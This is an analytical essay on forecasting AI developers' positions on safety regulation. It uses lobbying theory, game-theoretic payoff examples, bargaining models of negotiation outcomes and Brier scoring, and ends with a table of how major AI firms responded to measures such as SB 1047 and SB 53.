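Support for a safety measure is harder to sustain when developers compete with firms that a national law cannot reach. Genovese (2019) argues that a sector's pollution is more likely to influence its view of a climate agreement when the sector is exposed to trade. American AI developers are similarly exposed because they compete with Chinese open-weight models.

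This mechanism depends on costs that rise with output, such as running a safety filter on every query. A fixed cost of $20 million does not change how much either firm wants to sell, so the larger firm gains only if the cost drives a smaller competitor out or stops one from entering. The comparison of 4 per cent with 0.04 per cent shows which firm is likely to complain more, but not that the large firm benefits.

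Kennard tested the argument on publicly traded US companies by measuring the share of each firm's competitors in areas that relied on coal. When that share was one standard deviation above average, a firm was about 70 per cent more likely than the base rate to lobby for the 2009 bill. The emissions intensity of the firm's own area had a small, statistically insignificant effect. The result is a correlation, and location is only a rough proxy for cost, but the study supports looking at rivals' costs as well as a firm's own.

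### What silence and opposition can hide

A firm that would gain from a rule may have good reason not to lobby for it. In Kennard's model, when a policymaker places almost no value on regulation, the firms that would benefit spend almost nothing on lobbying, while their opponents still spend money to deter them. Her example is the Bush administration's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, when oil companies lobbied hard against it and nobody has found much pressure from firms in favor. Lobbying records from a government hostile to regulation can therefore make support look weaker than it would be under a friendlier one.

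Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, predicts a firm's strategy from whether a rule would help or harm the firm and how much pressure for regulation the firm perceives. A firm that expects to lose and thinks the rule can be stopped has reason to oppose it. If the same firm thinks some rule is coming anyway, it has reason to hedge by working for a version it can accept. Hedging can look like support in a policy paper, but a hedging firm starts to object when legislators strengthen the text.

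Opposition can be strategic too. *Breaking ranks* uses the term "strategic opposition" for cases where pressure from other members of a business coalition leads a firm to oppose an environmental policy. An analyst should therefore be careful about attributing a trade association's position to each of its members. For example, Google belongs to Chamber of Progress, which opposed the Illinois AI bill, but that membership is weak evidence of what Google wanted.

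### Why a firm may ask for a rule and refuse to go first

Costs also depend on what rivals do. For example, two developers may each be deciding whether to adopt a safety practice, such as a long test period before release. The table shows the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival adopts | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 4 | 0 |
| Firm abstains | 3 | 2 |

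Both do best if both adopt. A firm that adopts alone loses customers and gets 0. Let *p* be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that its rival will adopt. Adopting then has an expected payoff of 4*p*. Abstaining has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is better only if:

4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A firm that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will adopt the measure will not adopt it, even though it wants both of them to. The outcome depends on what the firm believes about its rival, and the analyst can look for evidence of those beliefs in what its executives say about competitors.

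If the 3 is changed to 5, a firm does best by abstaining while its rival adopts. This could happen if the rival's tests delay its model long enough for the firm to take its customers. Abstaining now has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Adopting would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and the firm will never adopt voluntarily, however much it trusts its rival.

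A law that binds both firms removes the choice to abstain. Each firm gets 4 under the law and 2 without it, so each prefers the law in either version of the game. A company can therefore ask for regulation and refuse to act first without contradicting itself. Dario Amodei gave this kind of reason in September for regulating all US frontier companies, saying it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

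The game shows only that "they could do it themselves if they cared" is a poor objection. It does not show that a particular company is sincere, since the payoffs are invented and a company could describe its situation this way for effect. The game also assumes that a law would bind every relevant rival. If a third developer stays outside the law, the payoff of 4 may fall below 2, in which case support would disappear.

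### Models with users and regulators

The two-firm game assumes that the rules are enforced. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Trust AI Regulation?*, which uses an evolutionary game, a model in which members of a population copy whoever is doing better. Its three populations are users, who choose whether to adopt AI; developers, who choose whether to make it safe; and regulators, who choose whether to enforce the rules.

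Safe AI costs developers more to build than unsafe AI. Users get the full benefit from safe AI, and a smaller benefit or a loss from unsafe AI. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI, whether or not the regulators enforce anything, and enforcement costs them money.

Let *x* be the share of users who adopt AI and *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules. Developers move towards safety when:

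penalty × *x* × *z* > extra cost of safety

In several of their simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set the penalty on developers for unsafe AI at 1.5 and the extra cost of safety at 0.5. With these values, if every user adopts AI, developers gain from building safely only when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. But in the basic model regulators never gain from enforcing them, so enforcement dies out however large the penalty. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and adopt no AI if it harms them.

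Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and unsafe development returns. In the second, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding of 4, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs 0.5. If it costs 5, which is more than the funding, the remedy fails.

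Later models change who does the monitoring. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad publicity replaces official penalties. It can encourage safe products, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if safety or access to the media costs too much. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the users, developers and regulators.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers, and defines trust as checking less often. Regulation appears only as a penalty, and the model includes no regulator who could neglect their duties. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The safe outcome requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least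 occasionally.

These models are more useful for forecasting compliance than support, because the developers in them can obey a rule or break it but cannot lobby for it, weaken it or write it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies, and that real companies might move to places with lighter rules. They also want researchers to test its predictions against evidence. The models assume that actors copy whoever does better, which fits frontier AI badly because there are only a handful of developers and often a single responsible agency. They also assume that the harm falls on users, who can stop using the product, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used it.

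An analyst should still consider the regulator's incentives. For the American AI Security Act, that means asking what the NSA would gain from a thorough review and what would happen to it if it missed a deadline. For private auditors, it means asking whether a developer can replace one that finds too many problems.

### Exclusion or fear

Critics have long suspected that leading AI companies ask for rules to shut out competitors. In September, after Amodei called for companies to slow down together and admit outside evaluators, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the companies of wanting a cartel and making a "bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which quotes him, argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot, while liability for harm grows with what a product does. Amodei asked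 for audits but did not mention liability.

Critics also question the timing. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that it has since done so at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel".

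Von Thun still believes that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Amodei had already recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023, as The American Conservative notes, so his position did not originate with the recent fall in rivals' prices. In a 2025 CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims, while others would depend on the future.

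The argument from fixed costs is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's main competitors include Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, by Townhall's own account, and could easily afford a $20 million audit. That cost would matter to start-ups, but most of them fall below thresholds like New York's. The exclusion argument is stronger for rules that open-weight developers could not follow however much they spent.

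Either motive can lead a company to support audits, so an analyst cannot infer the motive from that support. The analyst needs cases in which the two motives would lead the company to take different positions.

| What the analyst looks for | If the firm mainly wants to exclude rivals | If it mainly fears the risks |
|---|---|---|
| A useful rule that would cost the firm more than its rivals | Opposes it | Supports it |
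| An exemption for small firms with weak models | Resists it | Accepts it |
| A cheaper way for everyone to comply | Keeps it private | Shares it |
| An agency's choice of evaluators | Wants to choose its own | Accepts the agency's choice |

The third row follows from Kennard's model, in which cutting a rival's costs can reduce a firm's reason to support regulation.

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including limits on using AI to build more capable AI. He also wrote that companies which comply should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By Townhall's test, this counts against the exclusion reading, but only modestly, because keeping existing liability adds no new cost and Amodei wrote it after critics had pointed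 out the omission.

By a rough calculation, the proposed limit on self-improvement would delay Anthropic less than its rivals if they have no waiting period now. Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, apart from safety work, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 60-day law would add 46 days for Anthropic and 60 for each rival, so Anthropic's added delay would be 77 per cent of theirs. At 90 days, it would be 84 per cent.

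If the burden of a rule is measured in days of waiting, Anthropic would lose under either rule in a two-firm market, where the limit is 50 per cent. In a market of five firms, all under the law, it would gain slightly at 60 days and lose at 90. With unregulated Chinese competitors, it would probably lose at both. A company seeking an advantage could ask for a more favourable rule. But days are a crude measure, because a developer that relies heavily on its own models loses more research with each day of waiting, and outsiders cannot tell which developer relies on them most. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and a Google executive said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

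Anthropic has also accepted a setback alone, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the two-firm game, a company would do this only if adopting the measure alone were worth more to it than the value assumed in the table, perhaps because it values the reduction in risk or its reputation with customers. The delay is hard to check from outside, and *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, points out that Anthropic released two new frontier models earlier the same month.

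Evidence on evaluators is mixed. Anthropic had suggested that agencies could assign highly rated evaluators at random, which would limit its influence. But the company chose its current evaluators, and The American Conservative reports that it is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Sacks objects that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

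Some versions of the capture argument cannot be tested. Critics have accused Anthropic of trying to slow everyone down to protect its lead, and also of trying to slow Google down because Google is pulling ahead. If both situations count as evidence of the same motive, nothing about Anthropic's competitive position could count against it. A forecaster can leave the dispute open when self-interest and concern for safety would lead Anthropic to the same position on a bill. When they would lead to different positions, as on an amendment that exempts small developers, it is better to give each motive a probability than to choose one.

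### Changing the design to change support

An analyst who knows why an actor objects to a measure can often suggest a version the actor would accept. Each change also affects the actors who supported the original.

A legislature could fund audits through a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue instead of charging each firm $20 million. A firm with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, and a firm with $50 billion would pay $50 million. The smaller firm would have much less reason to object, but the larger one would pay two and a half times as much as before, which could weaken its support for the audits. Subsidies for firms that struggle to comply carry a similar risk. Kennard shows that in some cases they lead to weaker regulation, because the firm that can comply at low cost no longer gains enough from the rule to lobby for it.

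**Minimum participation.** An agreement can be written to take effect only after a certain number of developers or countries have joined. Suppose the two firms are offered a pledge that applies only if both sign. A firm that signs alone gets 2 instead of 0, because the pledge never takes effect. A firm that refuses also gets 2, even if its rival signs. If the rival signs with probability *p*, signing has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above zero. Signing is still the better choice when a firm would get 5 by abstaining while its rival adopts the measure, provided that both firms keep the pledge.

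The clause becomes harder to write with more firms. If all five developers have to join, any one of them can block the agreement, and Meta, which rejects pre-release review, might do so. If four are enough, each developer may hope to be the one that stays out.

Pledges mean little unless someone can verify that firms keep them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has argued that voluntary standards would work better with evaluators based permanently inside each company, who could check whether it followed the practices it claimed to follow. In the game where a firm gets 3 by abstaining while its rival adopts, if evaluators raise a firm's confidence that its rival will adopt from 50 to 80 per cent, adopting becomes better than abstaining. The expected payoff from adopting rises from 2 to 3.2, while the expected payoff from abstaining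 rises only from 2.5 to 2.8.

If the payoff from abstaining is 5, confidence that the rival will take part is not enough, and the agreement also needs a penalty for abstaining. A certain penalty greater than 1 would persuade a firm that was sure its rival would take part. A certain penalty greater than 2 would persuade a firm whatever it expected its rival to do.

A developer with valuable trade secrets may support a safety standard but oppose the inspections that would make it credible. Mowshowitz observes that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

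Phasing in a duty helps a growing firm because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of its revenue later. If a firm with $500 million in revenue grows by 50 per cent a year, a $20 million duty that starts in two years will take 1.8 per cent of its revenue instead of 4 per cent. The European Union started its carbon market on generous terms, giving major firms free permits between 2005 and 2008 before making the rules stricter.

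Firms may come to favor the lenient early phase and resist moving beyond it. *Market responses to global governance* argues that companies under lenient domestic rules can profit from international agreements that help to keep those rules lenient. Such a company may sincerely support the agreement but oppose the stricter rules that come next. Legislators can reduce this risk by writing the later duties and their dates into the original law, so that opponents have to repeal them instead of just blocking a new vote. The law will lose some support at the start, mostly from firms that were counting on the later stages never taking effect.

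## Turning the map of actors into a forecast

An analyst who has recorded each actor's position, resources and likely gains still has to combine them. The simplest tool is the power and interest grid, which plots each actor's power against its interest. "Interest" here means how much attention an actor pays to the issue, which is closer to salience than to lasting wants such as profit.

*Actor Analysis* gives advice for each corner of the grid. Actors with high power and high interest are key players. The problem owner should keep "context setters" (high power, low interest) satisfied and "subjects" (low power, high interest) informed. The "crowd", which has low power and low interest, needs little effort. Plus and minus signs mark the problem owner's supporters and opponents.

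The grid mainly shows whom to talk to. The Delft group's eight-cell table comes closer to a forecast because it gives an expected reaction for each kind of actor. It sorts actors by whether they are critical, whether their interests and objectives support or conflict with the problem owner's, and whether they are dedicated. An actor is dedicated if it is likely to use its resources because the problem affects its core interests or clearly harms or benefits it. The examples below are judgements about the American AI Security Act from the viewpoint of the coalition behind it.

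| Critical? | Dedicated? | Interests | Expected reaction | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Supportive | Takes part as a strong ally | House committee leaders who want mandatory testing |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting | May block changes ("biting dog") | Senators determined to stop any federal power over releases |
| Yes | No | Supportive | Indispensable but hard to activate | Senators who like the bill but care more about the economy |
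| Yes | No | Conflicting | May block, but not immediately ("sleeping dog") | The White House, while its voluntary framework is in place |
| No | Yes | Supportive | Takes part as a weak ally | Public First |
| No | Yes | Conflicting | Criticises ("barking dog") | Leading the Future |
| No | No | Supportive | Needs no involvement at first | Voters who favour testing but vote on other issues |
| No | No | Conflicting | Needs little attention at first ("stray dog") | Business customers who dislike waiting for new models |

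The textbook suggests trying to turn biting dogs into sleeping or barking ones, leaving sleeping dogs alone, and using education to activate critical actors who already agree.

In the New York water case, the analysts also used the table to make a conditional forecast. Delaware County, the problem owner, faced federal and state agencies that were critical but not dedicated, and whose interests neither supported nor opposed the county's. The analysts placed these agencies in both the supportive and the conflicting cells. They expected the agencies to stay passive while the county's pollution programme worked, and to side with New York City if it failed. A serious accident with an unreleased AI model could similarly prompt the White House to act, though its present cell does not show which side it would take.

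### The table's own risks

Like the rest of the analysis, the table is a snapshot, so *Actor Analysis* recommends updating it regularly and marking uncertain entries. An actor that is undecided or internally divided should be left out or appear in two cells with question marks. Question marks would also suit OpenAI's entry for the American AI Security Act, because the company accepts mandatory testing but rejects a power to block.

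The table's predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If the bill's sponsors expect OpenAI to fight the bill and leave it out of the drafting, they give its staff more reason to oppose it, and they never learn which amendment would have won the company over.

Finally, the table sorts everyone into supporters and opponents, as if the dispute had only two sides, so it doesn't help readers find deals that trade one issue for another. For example, a developer that dislikes federal review might accept it in return for preemption of state laws, but a single "supportive" or "conflicting" label wouldn't show that.

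### The compromise model

The eight cells describe reactions in words. The compromise model instead predicts where a negotiation will end on a numerical scale. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, credits Van den Bos with formalising it in 1991. The prediction is a weighted average of the actors' preferred outcomes:

outcome = sum of (capability × salience × position) / sum of (capability × salience)

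Capability is a single score for all the resources an actor could use on the issue. A highly capable actor that cares little about the issue (low salience) may therefore count for less than a weaker actor that cares a great deal.

The weighted average formula has some basis in bargaining theory. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén explain in *Evidence with insight* that if each actor's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, the formula approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of the deal that cooperating parties would reach. The weighted average minimizes the weighted sum of those squared distances.

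The approximation is most accurate when no deal would be much worse for everyone than any of the proposals. That may be true for governments that need a common rule, but it fits the American AI Security Act poorly. Meta rejects pre-release review, so the bill's failure would be close to the best result for Meta.

### A worked example

Suppose the issue is the government's power over model releases, on a scale from 0 (no review) to 100 (free to block releases). The order of the companies below loosely follows the positions in their policy papers, but the distances between them and all the capability and salience scores are invented for illustration.

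| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight (capability × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Anthropic | 90 | 40 | 90 | 3,600 | 324,000 |
| OpenAI | 55 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 220,000 |
| Google | 40 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| Microsoft | 90 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 144,000 |
| Meta | 10 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Total | | | | 21,400 | 960,000 |

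The predicted outcome is 960,000 / 21,400, or 44.9.

An analyst can also calculate a weighted median by adding up the actors' weights, starting from the lowest position, until they reach half the total, which here is 10,700. Meta and the White House together have 9,200, and adding Google brings the sum to 12,200, so the median is Google's position, 40.

Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on it.

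| Change | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40 |
| White House at 40 instead of 20 | 50.5 | 40 |
| Microsoft left out | 41.2 | 40 |
| OpenAI at 90 instead of 55 | 51.4 | 40 |

Leaving out Microsoft is a reasonable test, since its licensing proposal dates from 2023. The other two changes each move the mean by about six points, so misreading one position can matter as much as whether a company is included at all.

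None of these changes moves the median, but other changes can make it jump. If the White House's salience rose from 60 to 95, the median would fall from 40 to 20, while the mean would fall only to 41.4. An analyst should probably report both.

The mean has a different weakness because, as Golub notes, the compromise model does not penalize actors for taking extreme positions. If Anthropic claimed to want 100 instead of 90, the outcome predicted by the mean would rise by 1.7 points while the median stayed at 40, even if everyone else could see the exaggeration.

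The formula also treats the distance from 10 to 20 on the scale as equal to the distance from 80 to 90, but codes for policy statements can show only an order. The result has to correspond to a policy legislators could write into a bill. No bill would be exactly 45 per cent of the way to a government veto over releases, but 44.9 is close to mandatory testing without a power to block them, if that policy belongs at about 50.

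Most importantly, the example leaves out Congress, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. If Congress had the same weight as the White House, 6,000, the result could range from 35.0 to 56.9, depending on Congress's position. Even with Congress included, the formula could not represent a veto. The White House has 28 per cent of the weight in the example, but a president can stop a bill unless Congress overrides the veto.

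### Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a more elaborate model in which actors threaten one another and change their positions. It takes the same three inputs: position, capability and salience. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) summarises this model before presenting a successor.

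He never published the original computer code, which belonged to his former firm. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reconstructed the procedure from his papers. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Find the median.** Every actor compares each pair of positions and votes for the nearer one. Its votes increase with its capability, its salience and the difference in distance. The position that beats all the others is the median.
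2. **Estimate who would win each contest.** Suppose actor A considers challenging actor B. The analyst adds up the votes of everyone who prefers A's position to B's and divides them by all the votes cast on both sides. The result is A's probability of winning, *P*.
3. **Compare challenging with waiting.** A challenges B if it expects to do better that way than by leaving B alone. The analyst makes the same calculation for B, and for how each of them sees the other's choice.
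4. **Adjust for risk.** An actor is safer when its rivals expect to gain less from challenging it. The model uses this to estimate how willing each actor is to take risks, then repeats the third step.
5. **Predict what each pair will do.** If both expect to gain from a challenge, they fight. If both expect to lose, nothing changes. If only A expects to gain, B moves part of the way when A's expected gain is larger than B's expected loss, and all the way when it is smaller.
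6. **Move the actors and start again.** Each actor accepts the offer that its rivals can best enforce or, if the offers are equally enforceable, the one that requires the smallest move. The new positions become the inputs for another round.

The third step depends on B's salience, *s*, which the model treats as the probability that B will resist. If B doesn't resist, A wins without a contest:

value of challenging = *s* × [*P* × win + (1 − *P*) × lose] + (1 − *s*) × win

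If A waits, B may stay where it is, with probability *Q*, or drift towards the median:

value of waiting = *Q* × no change + (1 − *Q*) × drift

The illustrative figures above can be used to calculate the value to Anthropic of challenging Meta, ignoring the adjustment for risk. Meta's salience is 80, so *s* is 0.8. Adding up the votes gives Anthropic a 40.3 per cent chance of winning. The two companies are at opposite ends of the range, where winning is worth 2 and losing −2. Challenging is then worth 0.8 × (0.806 − 1.194) + 0.2 × 2, or about 0.09. Anthropic would probably lose a contest, but the value is positive because Meta might give in without one.

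If *Q* is 1, Meta will certainly stay where it is, so waiting is worth 0 and Anthropic should challenge. If *Q* is 0.5, Meta has an even chance of drifting from 10 to the median of 40. Valued in proportion to distance, that move is worth 0.75 to Anthropic, so waiting is worth 0.375 and Anthropic should leave Meta alone. Changing *Q* reverses the prediction even though nothing about either company has changed.

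Scholz and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. Bueno de Mesquita had used different values of *Q* in different papers, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changed the type of outcome predicted for some countries. Analysts should run the model with several values of *Q* unless they have evidence for one.

The data came from a European Community dispute over how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Member states wanted 4, 7 or 10 years. Bueno de Mesquita's published prediction was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on a little longer, and the governments settled on 8.83. The compromise formula gives 7.4 years with the same inputs. His model was much closer, but this is a single case from a chapter explaining his method.

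The reconstruction was less stable than the published prediction. Its median was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6 after the three that followed. An analyst could get quite different forecasts by stopping at different rounds. Scholz and colleagues also failed to reproduce an example that Bueno de Mesquita published in 1997. They had only his papers to work from and may have misread some of his steps. They judged it premature to build software agents on the model.

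### Claims of 90 per cent accuracy

The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who found it accurate about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700, but concedes that most of the reported assessments do not include the method used to measure accuracy. *The New Nostradamus* quotes a higher figure, 97 per cent, from a study of 21 European Community decisions.

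Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. If so, the model may have added little to what they already knew. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored Feder's distinction between forecasts that pointed in the right direction and those that hit the "bull's eye". In Feder's evaluation, the model hit the bull's eye in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts.

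This is a fair reply to Green, and it suggests that the model made the analysts' knowledge more precise. But outsiders cannot check what counted as a bull's eye or how hard the questions were. The difficulty matters because a forecaster who predicts that every newly introduced bill will fail may also be right 90 per cent of the time.

### Tests on European Union decisions

A better test gives every model the same cases and compares the models' errors. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König organised one for their book *The European Union Decides* (2006), covering 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from before the EU's 2004 enlargement. For each issue, researchers recorded the outcome, the positions of the 15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and how much each cared.

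The compromise model predicted best. Models based on formal voting procedures did worst as a group, and Bueno de Mesquita's older model did only slightly better. That model had matched the compromise model in an earlier, smaller comparison, but Schneider and colleagues attribute that result partly to luck.

Achen (2009) compared the models in *Evaluating political decision-making models*. According to Golub's account of his results, even the best-performing one, the compromise model, typically missed by 17 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. A plain average of the actors' positions, which ignores capability and salience, did just as well.

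Given that finding, an analyst would probably gain more from a week spent checking positions than from another week spent refining the capability scores. In the example of model releases, the plain average is 50.8 and the weighted average is 44.9, a difference of about six points, which is small compared with an error of about 20.

Capability is also hard to score accurately. Golub reports that when 18 informants rated the power of EU institutions from 0 to 100, their scores for the Commission under one procedure ranged from 22 to 100. If the White House scored 22 in the example instead of 100, the result would rise from 44.9 to 51.8. The number of formal votes an actor holds is not a reliable substitute, because EU member states with more votes did not get outcomes closer to their wishes.

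Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is an unfair test of his approach, because its members bargain repeatedly and seldom coerce one another. His newer model adds a fourth input, resolve, which is how firmly an actor holds its position instead of seeking agreement. He compared both his models with a simple average on three sets of EU issues. The table gives the mean error in points, with all actors treated as equally powerful.

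| Method | 9 issues with data on resolve | 37 issues with no existing EU policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older expected-utility model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Newer model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Average position, weighted by salience | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

He expected the 37 issues to be more competitive, since governments had no established policy to fall back on. The newer model did beat the average on these issues by 2.5 points. The older model, which he also designed for competitive settings, was still about ten points worse than the average.

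The result for the nine issues is impressive, but nine is a very small sample. The result also depended heavily on the scores for resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same middling score, the newer model's mean error on those issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2. He had no data on resolve for the other 162 issues, so their results may understate what the model can do. An analyst of AI policy would also struggle to get data on resolve, because a company gains from appearing more stubborn than it is.

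Most of these tests compared only the final outcome. In *Bargaining in the European Union*, Arregui, Stokman and Thomson point out that the models are about how individual actors shift their positions, and test those shifts directly. Testing the shifts matters for forecasting support because a model can predict the right outcome and still be wrong about which actors changed position.

The European results may not carry over to AI law in the United States. Schneider and colleagues think the compromise model did well because EU negotiators prefer unanimity even when a majority could impose its will, and because governments expect to need one another later. Congress has no comparable norm, and a majority party there often leaves the minority out. Every issue in the European data also had an outcome, whereas a forecast for an AI bill must first estimate whether anything will pass.

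Until someone tests the models on many AI decisions, the simple average is a sensible baseline. Before using a more complicated model, an analyst should check whether it would have beaten that average on past measures.

### Stating a probability and scoring it

None of these methods gives the probability that a measure will pass by a certain date. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that his models are imperfect on timing, but he does run simulations with varied inputs and report a range of results. In the example of model releases, if each position had an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent range for the result would be about 32 to 58. That range does not account for errors in the forecasting model or indicate when the result would be reached.

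For a bill, the analyst can go back to the critical actors and estimate each stage in turn. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 an analyst makes these estimates for a law with the main features of the American AI Security Act, to be enacted by 31 December 2027:

- The House passes it: 40 per cent.
- The Senate passes it, if the House does: 40 per cent.
- The president signs it or Congress overrides his veto, if both chambers pass it: 50 per cent.

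The forecast is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8 per cent, though these numbers are again illustrative. A real forecast should start with how often similar bills have become law, then adjust that rate using the map of actors. Writing down the stages also makes the forecast easier to revise. For example, a White House endorsement would change the third estimate directly and probably the second as well.

The forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. The analyst might count any federal law that requires a government review before release and generally forbids deployment until the developer carries out the reviewers' recommendations. A law that required only testing would not count. Without such a rule, the analyst could later claim that almost any AI law fulfilled the forecast.

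The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better. If Congress doesn't enact the law in time, the forecast of 8 per cent scores 0.08², or 0.0064. If it does, the score is (0.08 − 1)², or 0.8464. A forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way.

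Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst believes the chance is 8 per cent, forecasting 8 per cent gives an expected score of 0.0736. Rounding down to zero would worsen it to 0.08, and inflating the forecast to 20 per cent would worsen it to 0.088.

One result is very weak evidence of skill, and it takes many forecasts of unlikely events to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If one bill in 20 became law, an analyst who gave each bill an 8 per cent chance would have an average Brier score of 0.0484, and one who gave each 3 per cent would average 0.0479. Questions with less predictable answers and earlier deadlines are more informative. For this bill, the analyst could also forecast whether a House committee will approve it by 30 June 2027, or whether OpenAI will publicly ask for the blocking rule to be removed by 31 March. The second question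 tests the map of actors more directly, because the answer depends on one company's position instead of the whole of Congress.

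## Testing the method on AI developers

One scored forecast is little evidence of how well a method works, so it helps to test the method on many past decisions. Seven developers and six measures since 2024 give 42 possible positions. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In the table, "Partial" means that a company accepted part of a measure or praised it without endorsing it.

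| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code (2025) | Massachusetts proposal (2026) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support | Opposition | Partial | Support | Opposition | Support |
| Anthropic | Support | Partial | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Google | Support | Opposition | No statement found | Support | Opposition | Support |
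| Meta | Support | Opposition | Partial | Opposition | No statement found | Support |
| Microsoft | Support | No statement found | No statement found | Support | No statement found | No statement found |
| xAI | Support | Support | No statement found | Partial | No statement found | Support |
| Mistral | Support | No statement found | No statement found | Support | No statement found | No statement found |

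The Seoul and EU entries are based on official lists of signatories, and most of the California entries are based on companies' own letters and posts. A few entries have weaker evidence. The entry for xAI's support of SB 1047 is based on a post by Musk, who described the bill as a tough call. Meta's "partial" on SB 53 is based on a spokesperson's remark that the law was a positive step, made after the governor had signed it. The entry for Google's opposition in Massachusetts is based on press reports, beginning with The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

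### What the method would have predicted

Predictions follow a fixed rule, which limits how far an analyst can adjust them to fit a known result. If a developer had already taken a position on a similar obligation, the rule predicts that it will take its most recent position again. Otherwise, the rule predicts opposition if the measure would add a large cost or obstruct the way the developer releases models, and support if it would not. A prediction is correct only if it matches the exact category, so a "partial" result counts as a miss if the rule predicted support.

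At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The promise was easy to make, and five of the seven developers had made a similar one at the White House in 2023. The rule predicts that all seven would sign, and they did.

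California's SB 1047 was much stricter. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and the attorney general could have sued them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recommended testing and audits, so the rule predicts support from both companies. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic stopped short of endorsing it. The rule better predicts the positions of the other three developers, given that Musk had called for AI regulation for years, Google had wanted existing regulators to handle AI, and Meta published its models' weights.

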